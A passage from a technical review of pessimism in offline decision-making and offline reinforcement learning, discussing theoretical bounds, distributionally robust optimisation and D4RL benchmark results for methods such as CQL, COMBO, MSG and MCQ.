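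This guarantee is weak when some actions are rare in the data. With a hundred actions, every action needs almost 800 records before the published bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss. The theorem shows that all the rules can fail badly in a dataset where some actions appear once, but it can't be used to predict which of them will.

### Which actions need good records

More detailed bounds differ from rule to rule. The actions are numbered from best to worst, and $\Delta_i$ is how far action $i$ falls short of the best. Each rule's expected loss is at most $\delta$ plus the smallest value, over all $i$, of that rule's expression in the table.

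| Rule | Expression to minimise over $i$ |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | $\Delta_i+2w_i$ |
| Neutral | $\Delta_i+w_i+\max_{j>i}w_j$ |
| Optimistic | $\Delta_i+2\max_{j>i}w_j$ |

The pessimistic rule needs one good action with many records. The optimistic rule needs many records of every action worse than some good action, so that no bad action looks promising for lack of evidence. The neutral rule needs both, and since its expression is the average of the other two, its bound is never lower than both of theirs.

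Suppose doctors have recorded thousands of patients on each of several poor treatments and hardly anyone on the good ones. The pessimistic rule then recommends a poor treatment, and the optimistic rule recommends a good one. If the doctors had instead mostly used the good treatments, the optimistic rule would recommend a poor one that they had rarely tried.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the pattern favouring pessimism is far more common. They suppose that $m$ of the $A$ actions, drawn at random, have unlimited records and the others have one record each. The pessimistic bound then depends on the best action with unlimited records, and the optimistic bound on the worst action with a single record. The optimistic bound is lower only if the $m$ well-recorded actions are exactly the $m$ worst. That is one of 252 possible patterns when five of ten actions are well recorded, but one of two when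 one of two actions is. The reversed example is the same pattern with 101 actions, one of them well recorded.

Professionals tend to choose actions that work, however, so the pattern that favours optimism is even rarer in real records than in random draws. A company that has only ever tried one poor strategy fits that pattern.

Upper bounds need not reflect actual losses, so the paper also reports simulations. In one set, a hundred actions had true values spaced evenly between 0 and 1. Pessimism did best when 30% of the records came from either the best action or the tenth best. Optimism did best when the best action, or each of the ten best, had very few records. In another set, Xiao and colleagues gave a random half or quarter of the actions 100 records each and the rest fewer. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which pessimism beat both other rules approached 100%.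 With two actions, pessimism and optimism each won on half the problems.

### No rule is best on every problem

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can come close to the best achievable loss on each problem separately, even with two actions. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems, where action 1 is better in the first and action 2 is better by the same amount in the second. A rule with a slight bias towards action 1 errs far less often in the first problem and far more often in the second, and a bias towards action 2 does the reverse. A neutral rule errs equally often in both, and no rule can match each biased rule on the problem that favours it. The ratio between a rule's loss and the best achievable loss can therefore grow without limit as data accumulate.

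That ratio can be very large even when both losses are negligible. In one case from the proof, each action has 100 records and the true values are 1 and 0. The neutral rule picks the wrong action about 800 times in a thousand trillion. A rule that gives the better action a head start of one standard error does so about 4 times in a thousand trillion, roughly 200 times less often. The theorem rules out a universally optimal method, but a practitioner has no reason to prefer either rule in this example. The choice matters when important actions have few records, as in the reversed example.

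To find a criterion that does separate the rules, Xiao and colleagues divide the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. Under this criterion, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. This result largely follows from the weighting. When the best action has many records, its value is easy to estimate, so any loss counts heavily, and pessimism does well on these problems. When the best action has few records, a rule can lose a lot and still score well. Xiao and colleagues accordingly describe the result as a characterisation of pessimism, and it does not show that pessimism is the right choice for data of unknown quality.

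### How pessimism can also be provably optimal

Xiao and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to earlier claims that pessimism is optimal, including those of Jin and colleagues and Buckman and colleagues, but the theorems are compatible because they compare rules over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the coefficient $C^*$ does not exceed a stated limit. If the limit is 2, the best action must supply at least half the records. Jin and colleagues allow any data, but their bound is useful only when the data cover the best policy's path. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each action and let any action be the best, including the one with the fewest records.

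Suppose there are 10,000 records of a hundred actions, half of them from one action and about 50 from each of the others. If the common action is known to be the best, pessimism guarantees a loss on the order of $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.014, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the same records but no assumption about which action is best, no rule can guarantee a loss below the order of $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, which is ten times as large.

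The shared guarantee is most useful under uniform coverage, the strongest condition that Yin and colleagues list. This condition requires records of every reachable situation and action, though the rarest of a hundred actions can still supply at most 1% of the records. Under uniform coverage, the losses of all three rules shrink at the same rate as each other when the data grow, and pessimism has no special advantage.

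### Robustness to a different data distribution

In a second class of problems, every record is informative about every decision. A shop that has recorded its customers' daily demand can work out what any order quantity would have earned on each of those days. No order quantity lacks data, but the recorded days may still differ from the future. The ordinary method, the sample average approximation, picks the decision with the highest average reward over the records. Distributionally robust optimisation picks the decision with the highest average under the least favourable distribution near the recorded one:

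$$\max_x\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[f(x,Y)]+\frac1\lambda D(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)\Big\}.$$

Here $x$ is the decision, $Y$ the uncertain quantity (such as demand) and $f$ the reward. $\hat P_n$ gives each of the $n$ records equal weight, and $Q$ is an adversary's reweighting of them. The second term penalizes reweightings that are far from equal weights, as measured by a divergence $D$ such as Kullback–Leibler. As the strength $\lambda$ approaches 0, the penalty keeps $Q$ close to equal weights, and the method reduces to the sample average. A larger $\lambda$ lets the adversary move further from equal weights.

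*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) studies what this does on new data. For small $\lambda$ and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the adversary's best reply lowers a decision's average by about $\lambda/2$ times the variance of its reward. The penalty is therefore largest for decisions whose rewards vary widely from day to day. It resembles the pessimistic margin, but that margin shrinks as the shop collects more records, while the variance of daily rewards does not.

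A small amount of robustness reduces the variance much more than it changes the mean. The average reward is flat around the best decision, as the ground is at the top of a hill, so a small step away from it lowers the average only in proportion to the square of the step. The variance usually has a slope there and falls in direct proportion to the step. Gotoh and colleagues prove this for smooth rewards that are concave in the decision. Their formula for the change in the mean on new data has the form

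$$\text{change in mean}\approx -a\lambda^2+\frac{b\lambda}{n},$$

where $a$ is positive and $b$ may have either sign. The first term is the cost of leaving the top of the hill. The second arises because robustness alters how much the decision varies from one dataset to another, and how steeply the reward falls off around it. If $b$ is positive, the best strength is $\lambda=b/(2an)$, and it raises the mean by $b^2/(4an^2)$. Ten times as many records make that gain a hundred times smaller. If $b$ is negative, any small amount of robustness lowers the mean.

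Robustness raised average performance in one of their experiments and lowered it in the other. Both experiments estimated performance on new data by repeatedly resampling the records. In a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, a robustness strength of 0.2 improved the mean log-likelihood by about 1.1% and cut its variance by about 33%. At 0.4, the mean was about the same as without robustness and the variance was almost 40% lower. The other experiment chose a portfolio of ten industries from 50 months of returns. No amount of robustness raised the mean there, even though the model was highly uncertain with so little data. A strength of 3 cut the variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%.

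A common way to set the strength is to let the adversary choose any distribution within a 90%, 95% or 99% confidence region. In the portfolio problem, those levels gave strengths of 55, 58 and 63, whereas Gotoh and colleagues judged a value between 2 and 5 reasonable. On three later periods of 50 months, the portfolios from the confidence regions had low variance but substantially lower expected utility. A conventional confidence level can result in far more caution than the problem warrants because it does not depend on what is at stake in the decision.

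### When optimism beats the sample average

If $b$ is negative, the formula for the mean suggests a negative $\lambda$. In *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) interpret a negative $\lambda$ as distributionally optimistic optimisation, where the decision-maker picks the decision with the best average reward under the most favourable distribution near the data. For a finite dataset and smooth, concave rewards, they show that some robust or optimistic decision generally has a higher expected reward on new data than the decision that maximises the sample average. However, the decision-maker has to work out from limited data whether to be robust or optimistic, and how strongly.

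Gotoh and colleagues prove that the optimistic decision, even when it raises the mean, is always more sensitive than the sample-average decision to errors in the assumed distribution. Someone who tunes the strength only for the highest mean may therefore end up with a less robust decision than if they had ignored robustness.

### Why the gains vanish in large samples

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that with enough data neither method meaningfully improves on the sample average. The theorem also covers ordinary regularisation penalties. It assumes that the problem is smooth, that the number of decision variables is fixed, and that the strength of the method or penalty shrinks to 0 as the data grow.

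A small invented case shows the reasoning. A decision should match an unknown quantity $\mu$, the loss is half the squared error, and the data are $n$ measurements whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The sample average has an expected loss of $1/(2n)$. A cautious decision-maker multiplies it by $1-s$, which pulls it towards 0 and changes the expected loss to

$$\frac12\Big[\frac{(1-s)^2}{n}+s^2\mu^2\Big].$$

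The pull reduces the random error but adds a bias. If $s$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, neither effect is noticeable. If $s$ is much larger, the bias dominates and the loss rises. At $s=1/\sqrt n$ with $\mu=1$, the bias alone contributes as much as the sample average's entire loss. The best setting for $\mu=1$ is $s=1/(n+1)$, which cuts the expected loss by a fraction $1/(n+1)$. This reduction is 50% with one measurement, 9% with ten and 1% with a hundred.

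Lam's result covers the whole distribution of the loss as well as its mean. In the limit, the sample average is at least as good under any measure that penalises larger losses at a constant or increasing rate. Lam concedes that a well-chosen penalty can still lower the expected loss by an amount of order $1/n^2$, the same order as in Gotoh and colleagues' formula. He considers this negligible because the sample average's loss is of order $1/n$ and the penalty also adds fluctuations of order $1/n^{3/2}$. Gotoh and colleagues see no contradiction, because they study moderate datasets and Lam studies the limit.

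The two sides disagree about variance. Lam argues that the variance of individual rewards matters little when someone uses a decision many times, because the fluctuations average out, and that any aversion to risk belongs in the reward function from the start. Gotoh and colleagues treat the variance as a measure of how much worse the decision could perform if the assumed distribution is wrong. Averaging over many uses does not remove this error, so the case for robustness is strongest when conditions may change after the data are gathered.

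Lam lists several settings outside the theorem. With small samples, some inventory control methods consistently beat the sample average. When there are many decision variables relative to the data, penalties that favour simple solutions can help a great deal. In some non-smooth problems, the loss falls as $1/n$ with robust optimisation but as $1/\sqrt n$ with the sample average. A decision-maker with many related problems can also gain by pulling their solutions towards a common value, which is also possible in the hundred-action examples. Those examples also fall outside the theorem because each record concerns only one action, so more records of one action do not reduce the uncertainty about another.

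Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, call an improvement first-order if it reduces the loss by a fixed fraction however large the dataset becomes. For a broad class of smooth problems, they prove that such an improvement requires additional information that is correct, a correction in a direction where that information helps, and a correction strength that does not shrink as data accumulate. In the measurement example, suppose the decision-maker has good reason to believe that $\mu$ is 0. If $\mu$ is 0, a pull of $s=0.5$ cuts the expected loss by 75% at every sample size. If $\mu$ is actually 1, the same pull leaves a loss of at least 0.125, however much data is collected.

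The same method can therefore help in one problem and be useless in a similar one. Lam and Wang show that a common form of distributionally robust optimisation can give a first-order gain in least-squares regression when the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. With Gaussian errors, it gives no such gain at any strength. For regression that minimises absolute errors, the method can give a first-order gain with Gaussian errors but not with Laplace errors. In each case without a gain, the ordinary method is already the maximum-likelihood estimator for that error distribution, so it leaves no unused information to exploit.

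## Did pessimism raise average returns in offline reinforcement learning?

The theorems assume that the learner has a valid bound on the error of every estimate. Practical offline learners use neural networks, which give a value for any action, including actions nobody has tried. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes how ordinary value learning then fails, citing earlier work on the problem by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup.

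The learner fits a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. For each record of a situation, an action, a reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose in $s'$. The reward in the target comes from the data, but $a'$ need not. Training also steers the policy towards actions with high Q-values, so $a'$ is often an untried action whose value the network has guessed too high. Suppose the recorded actions in $s'$ are worth 50 and the network guesses 80 for an untried one. The target for the previous step is then about 30 too high, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the step before that inherits nearly all of the error. A learner that could run new trials would take the action,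 see the real result and correct its guess.

Offline reinforcement learning can greatly overestimate returns. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted with actual returns for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose discounted return is a few hundred at most. When they trained two networks and used the lower estimate, a standard guard against overestimation, the prediction was still 3.7 million too high on one dataset and 26 trillion too high on another. With twenty networks, the errors on those datasets were 24,000 and 885,000.

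### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the evidence on pessimism comes from D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. All its robots are simulated. Researchers train a policy on a dataset, run it in the simulator and convert its average return to a normalised score:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{policy's return}-\text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return}-\text{random policy's return}}.$$

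A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100, though scores can fall outside that range. Ratios of scores can mislead, because a rise from 1 to 5 is fivefold but covers only 4% of the distance from random to expert.

The most common tasks use the hopper, a two-legged walker (walker2d) and a running robot (halfcheetah). Each has several datasets, named after the policies that produced them. "Random" data come from random actions, "medium" data from a partly trained policy and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" data, which Kumar and colleagues call "mixed", contain everything recorded while the medium policy was learning. Other datasets combine two sources, such as medium and expert data. D4RL also includes mazes for a four-legged robot (AntMaze), tasks for a robotic hand (Adroit) and a kitchen in which a robot arm moves several objects.

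### Conservative Q-learning and its lower bound

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds one penalty to the usual training objective. Its main version minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy as it appears in the data and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared error is ordinary value learning. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, so minimising it lowers whichever values are highest. The subtracted term raises the values of recorded actions.

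How strongly the penalty changes an action's value depends on $e^{Q(s,a)}$ divided by its sum over all actions, and on the action's share of the records. Suppose the only recorded action has a value of 2 and an untried action has a value of 5. For the untried action, the first quantity is 0.95 and the second is 0, so the penalty lowers its value with strength $0.95\alpha$ and raises the recorded action's value with the same strength. If the two values were swapped, the strength would be only $0.05\alpha$. The squared error keeps the recorded action's value close to what the data support, but it has no term for the untried action.

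Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound for a version of the loss that pushes down the current policy's own actions. Apart from sampling error, the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ falls below its true value by at least the discounted sum, over the situations it goes on to meet, of

$$\alpha\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\Big).$$

This is 0 if the policy copies the data. If the policy always takes the same action, it is $9\alpha$ when that action makes up 10% of the records and about $0.11\alpha$ when it makes up 90%. The bound applies to the policy's average value, so the value estimates for individual recorded actions can still be too high.

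The discount in this formula depends on an action's share of the records, so ten records out of a hundred give the same discount as 100,000 out of a million. Buckman and colleagues therefore group CQL with methods that constrain the policy, not with those that measure uncertainty. The proofs for CQL cover tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. In the test on three hopper datasets, CQL's predictions were 7 to 43 below the actual returns.

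### Where CQL's gains appeared

For robot control, Kumar and colleagues built CQL by adding about 20 lines of code to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard value-learning method, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of pessimism. The table averages the published scores over the three robots. Behaviour cloning is plain imitation, in which a network learns to predict the recorded action.

| Dataset | SAC | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
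|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.3 | 4.5 | 17.7 |
| Medium | −0.9 | 23.9 | 60.5 |
| Expert | −0.5 | 113.9 | 122.9 |
| Mixed (medium-replay) | 1.0 | 20.5 | 40.5 |
| Medium-expert | 1.8 | 53.0 | 90.7 |
| Random-expert | 19.8 | 4.0 | 98.0 |

On the medium and expert data, ordinary value learning did no better than random actions, and pessimism raised the average by 61 and 123 points, respectively. On the random data, the gain was about 2 points. Random actions cover much of what the robot can do, so ordinary value learning has fewer untried actions to overestimate.

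According to the paper's abstract, CQL often achieves two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. On the three robots, gains at least that large appeared mainly where the data came from several policies. On the hopper's mixed data, CQL scored 48.6 and the next best method scored 25.3. On walker2d's random-expert data, the scores were 91.1 and 2.7. On the nine datasets from a single policy, CQL scored below the best earlier method five times, by at most 3.4 points. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later found that CQL's scores on random-expert data fell as the share of random data grew.

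One large reported gain looks like the result of a copying error. For walker2d's medium-expert data, the table in Kumar and colleagues' paper gives CQL 98.7 and the best earlier method 11.3, but all five comparison scores in that row are identical to those in the row for the mixed data. *COMBO*, by Yu, Kumar and colleagues, takes its comparison scores from the D4RL paper and lists 81.6 for the best of the same earlier methods. Measured against that score, CQL's gain is about a fifth rather than almost ninefold.

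On Atari games, the advantage of pessimism depended on the amount of data. Kumar and colleagues trained on 1% or 10% of the play recorded by another learning agent. With 1%, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, against 384 for the better of two non-pessimistic methods. With 10%, CQL's score barely changed, while the better non-pessimistic score was 8,624. At least one non-pessimistic method also beat CQL on two of the five games, Seaquest and Asterix, with 10% of the data. This fits the theory, in which naive learners catch up as coverage improves.

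All the benchmark scores in these tables are means, and the D4RL scores are means over four training runs. They show that pessimism raised average returns, but not how poorly the worst runs performed.

### Adding a learned model

CQL lowers values only in situations that the records contain. COMBO also learns a model of the robot's movement and uses it to simulate short runs, which may reach situations outside the records. It lowers the values of the simulated situations and actions, raises those of the recorded ones, and trains on both kinds of data. This makes it less cautious than CQL about the recorded actions.

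Earlier model-based methods subtracted an estimate of the model's error from the reward, but COMBO does not need such an estimate. Yu and colleagues tested one, the largest variance predicted by any network in an ensemble, and found that it predicted the model's true error poorly on two tasks that required new behaviour.

COMBO averaged 66.9 on the medium-replay data, against 42.5 for CQL. Yu and colleagues report that COMBO scored highest on nine of twelve D4RL datasets. Including behaviour cloning in the comparison reduces the count to eight, because cloning scored 111.9 on the hopper's medium-expert data and COMBO scored 111.1.

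The difference between COMBO and CQL was larger when the task changed after data collection. In one test, the data came from a halfcheetah learning to run, but the new task rewarded jumping as high as possible. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. COMBO averaged 5,309, and two model-based methods that subtracted an uncertainty estimate averaged 4,017 and 3,229. CQL, the most restrictive of these four pessimistic methods, averaged 741, less than half the best recorded score.

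Experiments with camera images offer a rough test of pessimism in a model-based learner. COMBO and one comparison method both trained on simulated data from a learned model, but only COMBO had a conservative penalty. On a walking task, COMBO scored 57.7 with medium data, while the method without the penalty scored 61.7. COMBO led by 76.4 to 47.3 with medium-expert data and by 61.1 to 13.2 with expert data. On a task where a robot arm had to open a door, the method without the penalty always failed, while COMBO succeeded 100% of the time with medium-expert data and 96.7% with expert data. Pessimism lowered the score slightly on the medium data and helped most when the data were narrow. The walking scores are means over three training runs. Most of the other results are means over six, with 95% confidence intervals for COMBO. These intervals describe uncertainty about the mean and don't show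 how bad the worst run was.

### Measuring uncertainty with many networks

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, returned to the lower confidence bound. Their method, MSG, trains an ensemble of Q-networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so the spread of their answers serves as a measure of uncertainty. The policy then maximises

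$$\text{mean}_i\,Q_i(s,a)-k\cdot\text{sd}_i\,Q_i(s,a),$$

with $k$ equal to 4 or 8 in the main experiments. An optional penalty like CQL's can be added.

The largest gains came in AntMaze, where the robot receives a reward only when it reaches the far corner. In the two large mazes, MSG with 64 networks scored 72.6 and 71.4. Ghasemipour and colleagues could not reproduce CQL's AntMaze results despite extensive tuning, so they used its published scores, which were 15.8 and 14.9 in these mazes. The best earlier scores they compared with were 39.6 and 47.5. In the smallest maze with varied data, CQL scored 84.0, slightly higher than MSG's 81.8. On the hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah, MSG scored about the same as well-tuned rivals.

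MSG's performance depended heavily on letting each network in the ensemble compute its own target. Many earlier methods combined the ensemble into a single cautious target and trained every network towards it, whereas MSG applies the caution only at the end. Switching MSG to a shared target changed only two lines of code, but the method then failed completely in the harder AntMaze tasks. On the simpler robots, four networks with a shared lower confidence bound did worse than a single network.

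This happens because a shared target subtracts the spread at every step of training. The networks then generalise each subtraction to other situations, which can change its sign. In 221 of 1,000 small simulated problems, the intended penalty was a bonus for at least one action, so a method designed to be pessimistic can be optimistic in practice.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble. In one large maze, MSG scored 46.8 with four networks and 72.6 with 64. On the simpler robots, the same increase made no noticeable difference. The CQL-style penalty was most useful for small ensembles and for data with little variety, since an ensemble trained only on good actions has no basis for estimating the value of bad ones. With 64 networks, MSG did best in one of the large mazes without this penalty. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights need less compute, but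 they were unreliable in AntMaze.

MSG's uncertainty measure has no guarantee for networks of ordinary size, a gap Buckman and colleagues had pointed out, but MSG's scores show that an approximate measure can be useful. The MSG paper averages these scores over training runs at the best settings found, and reports their spread but no separate result for the worst runs.

### Changing the quality of the data

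D4RL offers only a few levels of data quality. Buckman and colleagues varied quality continuously in a grid of 64 squares with four moves on each. A move went in a random direction 20% of the time, and each move on each square had its own probability of a reward. They recorded 2,000 moves by a policy that they varied from fully random to optimal. They compared imitation, naive planning, an uncertainty penalty and a penalty for departing from the data.

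Naive planning did well on random data, which averaged about eight records for each of the 256 combinations of square and move. It did badly when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy, because many combinations were missing. Imitation showed the opposite pattern and was only as good as the policy it copied. The uncertainty penalty gave the best results overall. The penalty for departing from the data performed much like imitation, but somewhat better.

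In a second test, the recorded policy acted at random half the time and the dataset grew from one move to 200,000. Naive planning and the uncertainty penalty both approached the best possible performance. As the paper's theory had predicted, the penalty for departures did not.

Buckman and colleagues then used neural networks on four MinAtar games, which are simplified versions of Atari games. Each dataset had 500,000 steps. They could use only the penalty for departures here, and it generally combined the strengths of imitation and the naive learner, matching imitation on near-optimal data and improving on it when the data were more varied. In Freeway, however, the pessimistic learner barely improved on imitation, while the naive one was close to optimal on data of intermediate randomness.

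Buckman and colleagues fixed the strength of pessimism at 1 in the grid and 0.25 in the games, so the tests show the effect of data quality, not of the amount of caution. The grid results are averages of 1,000 trials. The graphs for the games show the mean, lowest and highest of three runs, which gives some idea of how badly a run can go, but three runs are too few to estimate how often bad ones occur. Performance in the games varied widely during training, so Buckman and colleagues recommend fixing the number of training steps in advance to avoid picking a moment when performance happens to be high.

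### Is the gain just imitation?

Pessimism keeps a learner near the data, and imitation does the same without estimating values. If the recorded policy is good, much of pessimism's improvement over ordinary value learning could come from copying that policy. Results on the expert datasets support this explanation. Behaviour cloning averaged 113.9 and CQL 122.9, and the whole difference came from walker2d. On the hopper's medium-expert data, cloning led by about a point.

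Cloning does much worse on mixtures of good and bad data because it copies both. On random-expert data, it averaged 4.0 and CQL averaged 98.0. CQL used the rewards to distinguish the good data from the bad, but a high score does not require any new behaviour, since copying only the expert's half of the data would also produce one.

AntMaze is a better test of whether a method does more than copy, because the learner has to join parts of different recorded runs into a route that reaches the goal. Behaviour cloning scored 0 in all the medium and large mazes, while CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7 in the two medium ones.

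Results were less clear on data from human operators. D4RL's "human" datasets contain only about 25 demonstrations of a robotic hand, so they don't cover most situations. On a pen task, CQL's best version scored 55.8 and cloning scored 34.4. On a larger dataset for the same task, generated partly by a cloned policy, cloning scored 56.9 and CQL 40.3. On the ball-moving task, every method scored below 1. On the kitchen tasks, the better version of CQL beat cloning on all three datasets, by 5 to 16 points.

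### Agents trained on the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much performance depended on the reward. They replaced the rewards in the data with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then trained five existing offline algorithms on the altered data. The study trained about 16,000 agents, including the tuning runs.

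Some agents trained on wrong rewards still performed well, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward. For example, the recorded runs in the hopper's medium data lasted 457 steps on average before the robot fell or reached the 1,000-step limit, and a cloned policy lasted 541. An agent trained with ATAC, a provably pessimistic method, lasted 808 steps with the true reward and between 997 and 1,000 with zero, random or negated rewards.

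Li and colleagues explain this by a combination of pessimism and the way the data were collected. A sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves approximately as if it were solving

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to never leaving the data},$$

where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the dataset contains. The constraint covers the whole future, so the learner must avoid any familiar action that would later lead somewhere unfamiliar. Behaviour cloning has no such foresight. With the hopper, recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contain only situations in which it is upright. To stay within them, the learner has to keep its balance.

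Even negating the reward may not change this. Suppose each upright step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so staying upright forever has a value of −100. An ordinary learner would learn to fall at once to end the negative rewards. A learner that assigns a value of −200 to everything outside the data would learn to stay upright.

Staying upright raises the true score only if long runs also score well. In the hopper's medium data, a run's score was almost proportional to its length, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. Expert data have a similar effect for a different reason. A policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert.

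CQL was more sensitive to the change than ATAC, but part of its sensitivity came from a second change to the data. Li and colleagues removed the recorded moments of falling from the hopper and walker2d data. Otherwise a fall would count as familiar, and the learner could stay within the data by falling. They also ran CQL with the true reward and the falls removed, which separates the two effects:

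| Dataset | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 57.2 | | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 75.2 | | 81.2 | 42.4 |

With the falls removed from walker2d's medium data, CQL failed even with the true reward, so its score of 2.0 with zero reward does not show that the reward mattered. ATAC's results with the true reward were similar with and without the falls. Halfcheetah runs never end early, so their scores are easier to interpret. On halfcheetah's medium data, CQL scored 43.2 without any reward information, about as well as imitation, and the true reward added 14 points. On the medium-expert data, the true reward did not improve on the score with zero reward,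 although a negated reward roughly halved it.

Without a length bias, agents trained with wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation. They also did worse than agents trained with the true reward on the medium-replay data for the hopper and walker2d, where the recorded policies varied more. When a learner can stay within the data in many ways, it needs the reward to choose among them. Greater variety improves the best policy a learner could find but makes the learner more dependent on a correct reward.

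The same effect appeared in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Successful runs ended at the goal, which the learner treated as a place where it could stay forever, while failed runs stopped after 500 steps. ATAC and a second provably pessimistic method, PSPI, generally matched or beat behaviour cloning even when trained on wrong rewards. However, cloning often beat offline reinforcement learning trained on the true reward on these tasks.

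Some information about the true reward did reach the agents, because Li and colleagues used true scores to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be. For D4RL, they tried each setting with two random seeds and then ran the best one with ten new seeds. The optimizer's curse appeared again in one case, where PSPI averaged 101.1 in the tuning runs and 58.8 in the final ones.

A high D4RL score can therefore come from how the data were collected as well as from good use of the reward. Li and colleagues suggest also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to see how well it does without useful reward information.

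Their main scores are means over ten seeds, with 50 test runs per seed, and include a standard error. They did not report the worst runs separately, but they measured safety in another experiment, in which simulated robots had to avoid hazards. They deleted every recorded step that broke a safety rule and ran ATAC, unchanged, on the rest. Its average violation score stayed within the limit on nine of 16 tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety method for each task. On the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's average score was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit.

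## When did pessimism hold offline learning back?

Pessimism raised average returns mainly by keeping learners away from untried actions whose value they had overestimated. When the untried actions are good, avoiding them lowers average returns.

A strict policy constraint may lead the learner to copy a poor behaviour policy, because the constraint penalises even well-supported departures from that policy.

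Too much pessimism can also stop a learner from combining the good parts of different recorded runs. Suppose one run through a maze starts well and then takes a wrong turn, while another starts badly and finishes well. If the two runs come close but never meet, the learner needs an unrecorded step to switch between them. A heavy penalty on unrecorded actions can make that step look worse than the wrong turn.

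Pessimism causes a third problem once the learner is allowed to run new trials. A policy that avoids unfamiliar actions collects little data on them, so its low estimates of their value go uncorrected.

### Mildly conservative Q-learning

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that pessimism should be just strong enough to stop untried actions from being chosen. CQL pushes down the values of untried actions that look attractive, but it does not specify what those values should be. The milder method, MCQ, gives every untried action in situation $s$ the target

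$$\max_{a'\text{ recorded in }s}Q(s,a')-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. If the recorded actions are worth 50 and 42 and the network guesses 80 for an untried one, the target for the untried action is just under 50. The learner still prefers the best recorded action, but its value estimates no longer drop sharply at the edge of the data.

With continuous situations and actions, the learner cannot look up every action that the behaviour policy might have taken. The practical version therefore trains a generative model to imitate that policy, draws ten actions from the model and uses the highest of their estimated values as the target. The training loss gives weight $\lambda$ to ordinary value learning on the records and weight $1-\lambda$ to moving the estimated values of the current policy's actions towards this target.

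Imperfect imitation can still cause overestimation. Lyu and colleagues prove that the target exceeds the best recorded value by at most

$$\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^N\big)\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the generative model's largest error in any situation, $N$ the number of actions drawn and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. With ten actions, a largest reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.1% allows an excess of about 2, and an error of 1% allows about 18. The highest possible value is 100, so the guarantee is strong only if the imitation is very accurate.

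The table shows published scores averaged over hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah. SAC is again the method that learns values without pessimism. The datasets come from a later version of D4RL than the original CQL paper used, so the scores differ from those given earlier.

| Dataset | SAC | Behaviour cloning | CQL | MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.5 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 18.6 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 77.9 |
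| Medium-replay | 2.6 | 24.8 | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| Medium-expert | 10.3 | 62.7 | 96.4 | 104.3 |
| Expert | 0.2 | 102.1 | 100.4 | 104.9 |

MCQ scored higher than CQL on 13 of the 15 datasets, and the gap was smallest on expert data, where imitation is a good strategy. On medium data, CQL scored barely higher than imitation, and MCQ scored another 20 points higher. On random data, CQL's pessimism lowered its average below that of ordinary value learning because of halfcheetah, where SAC scored 29.7, MCQ 28.5 and CQL 17.5.

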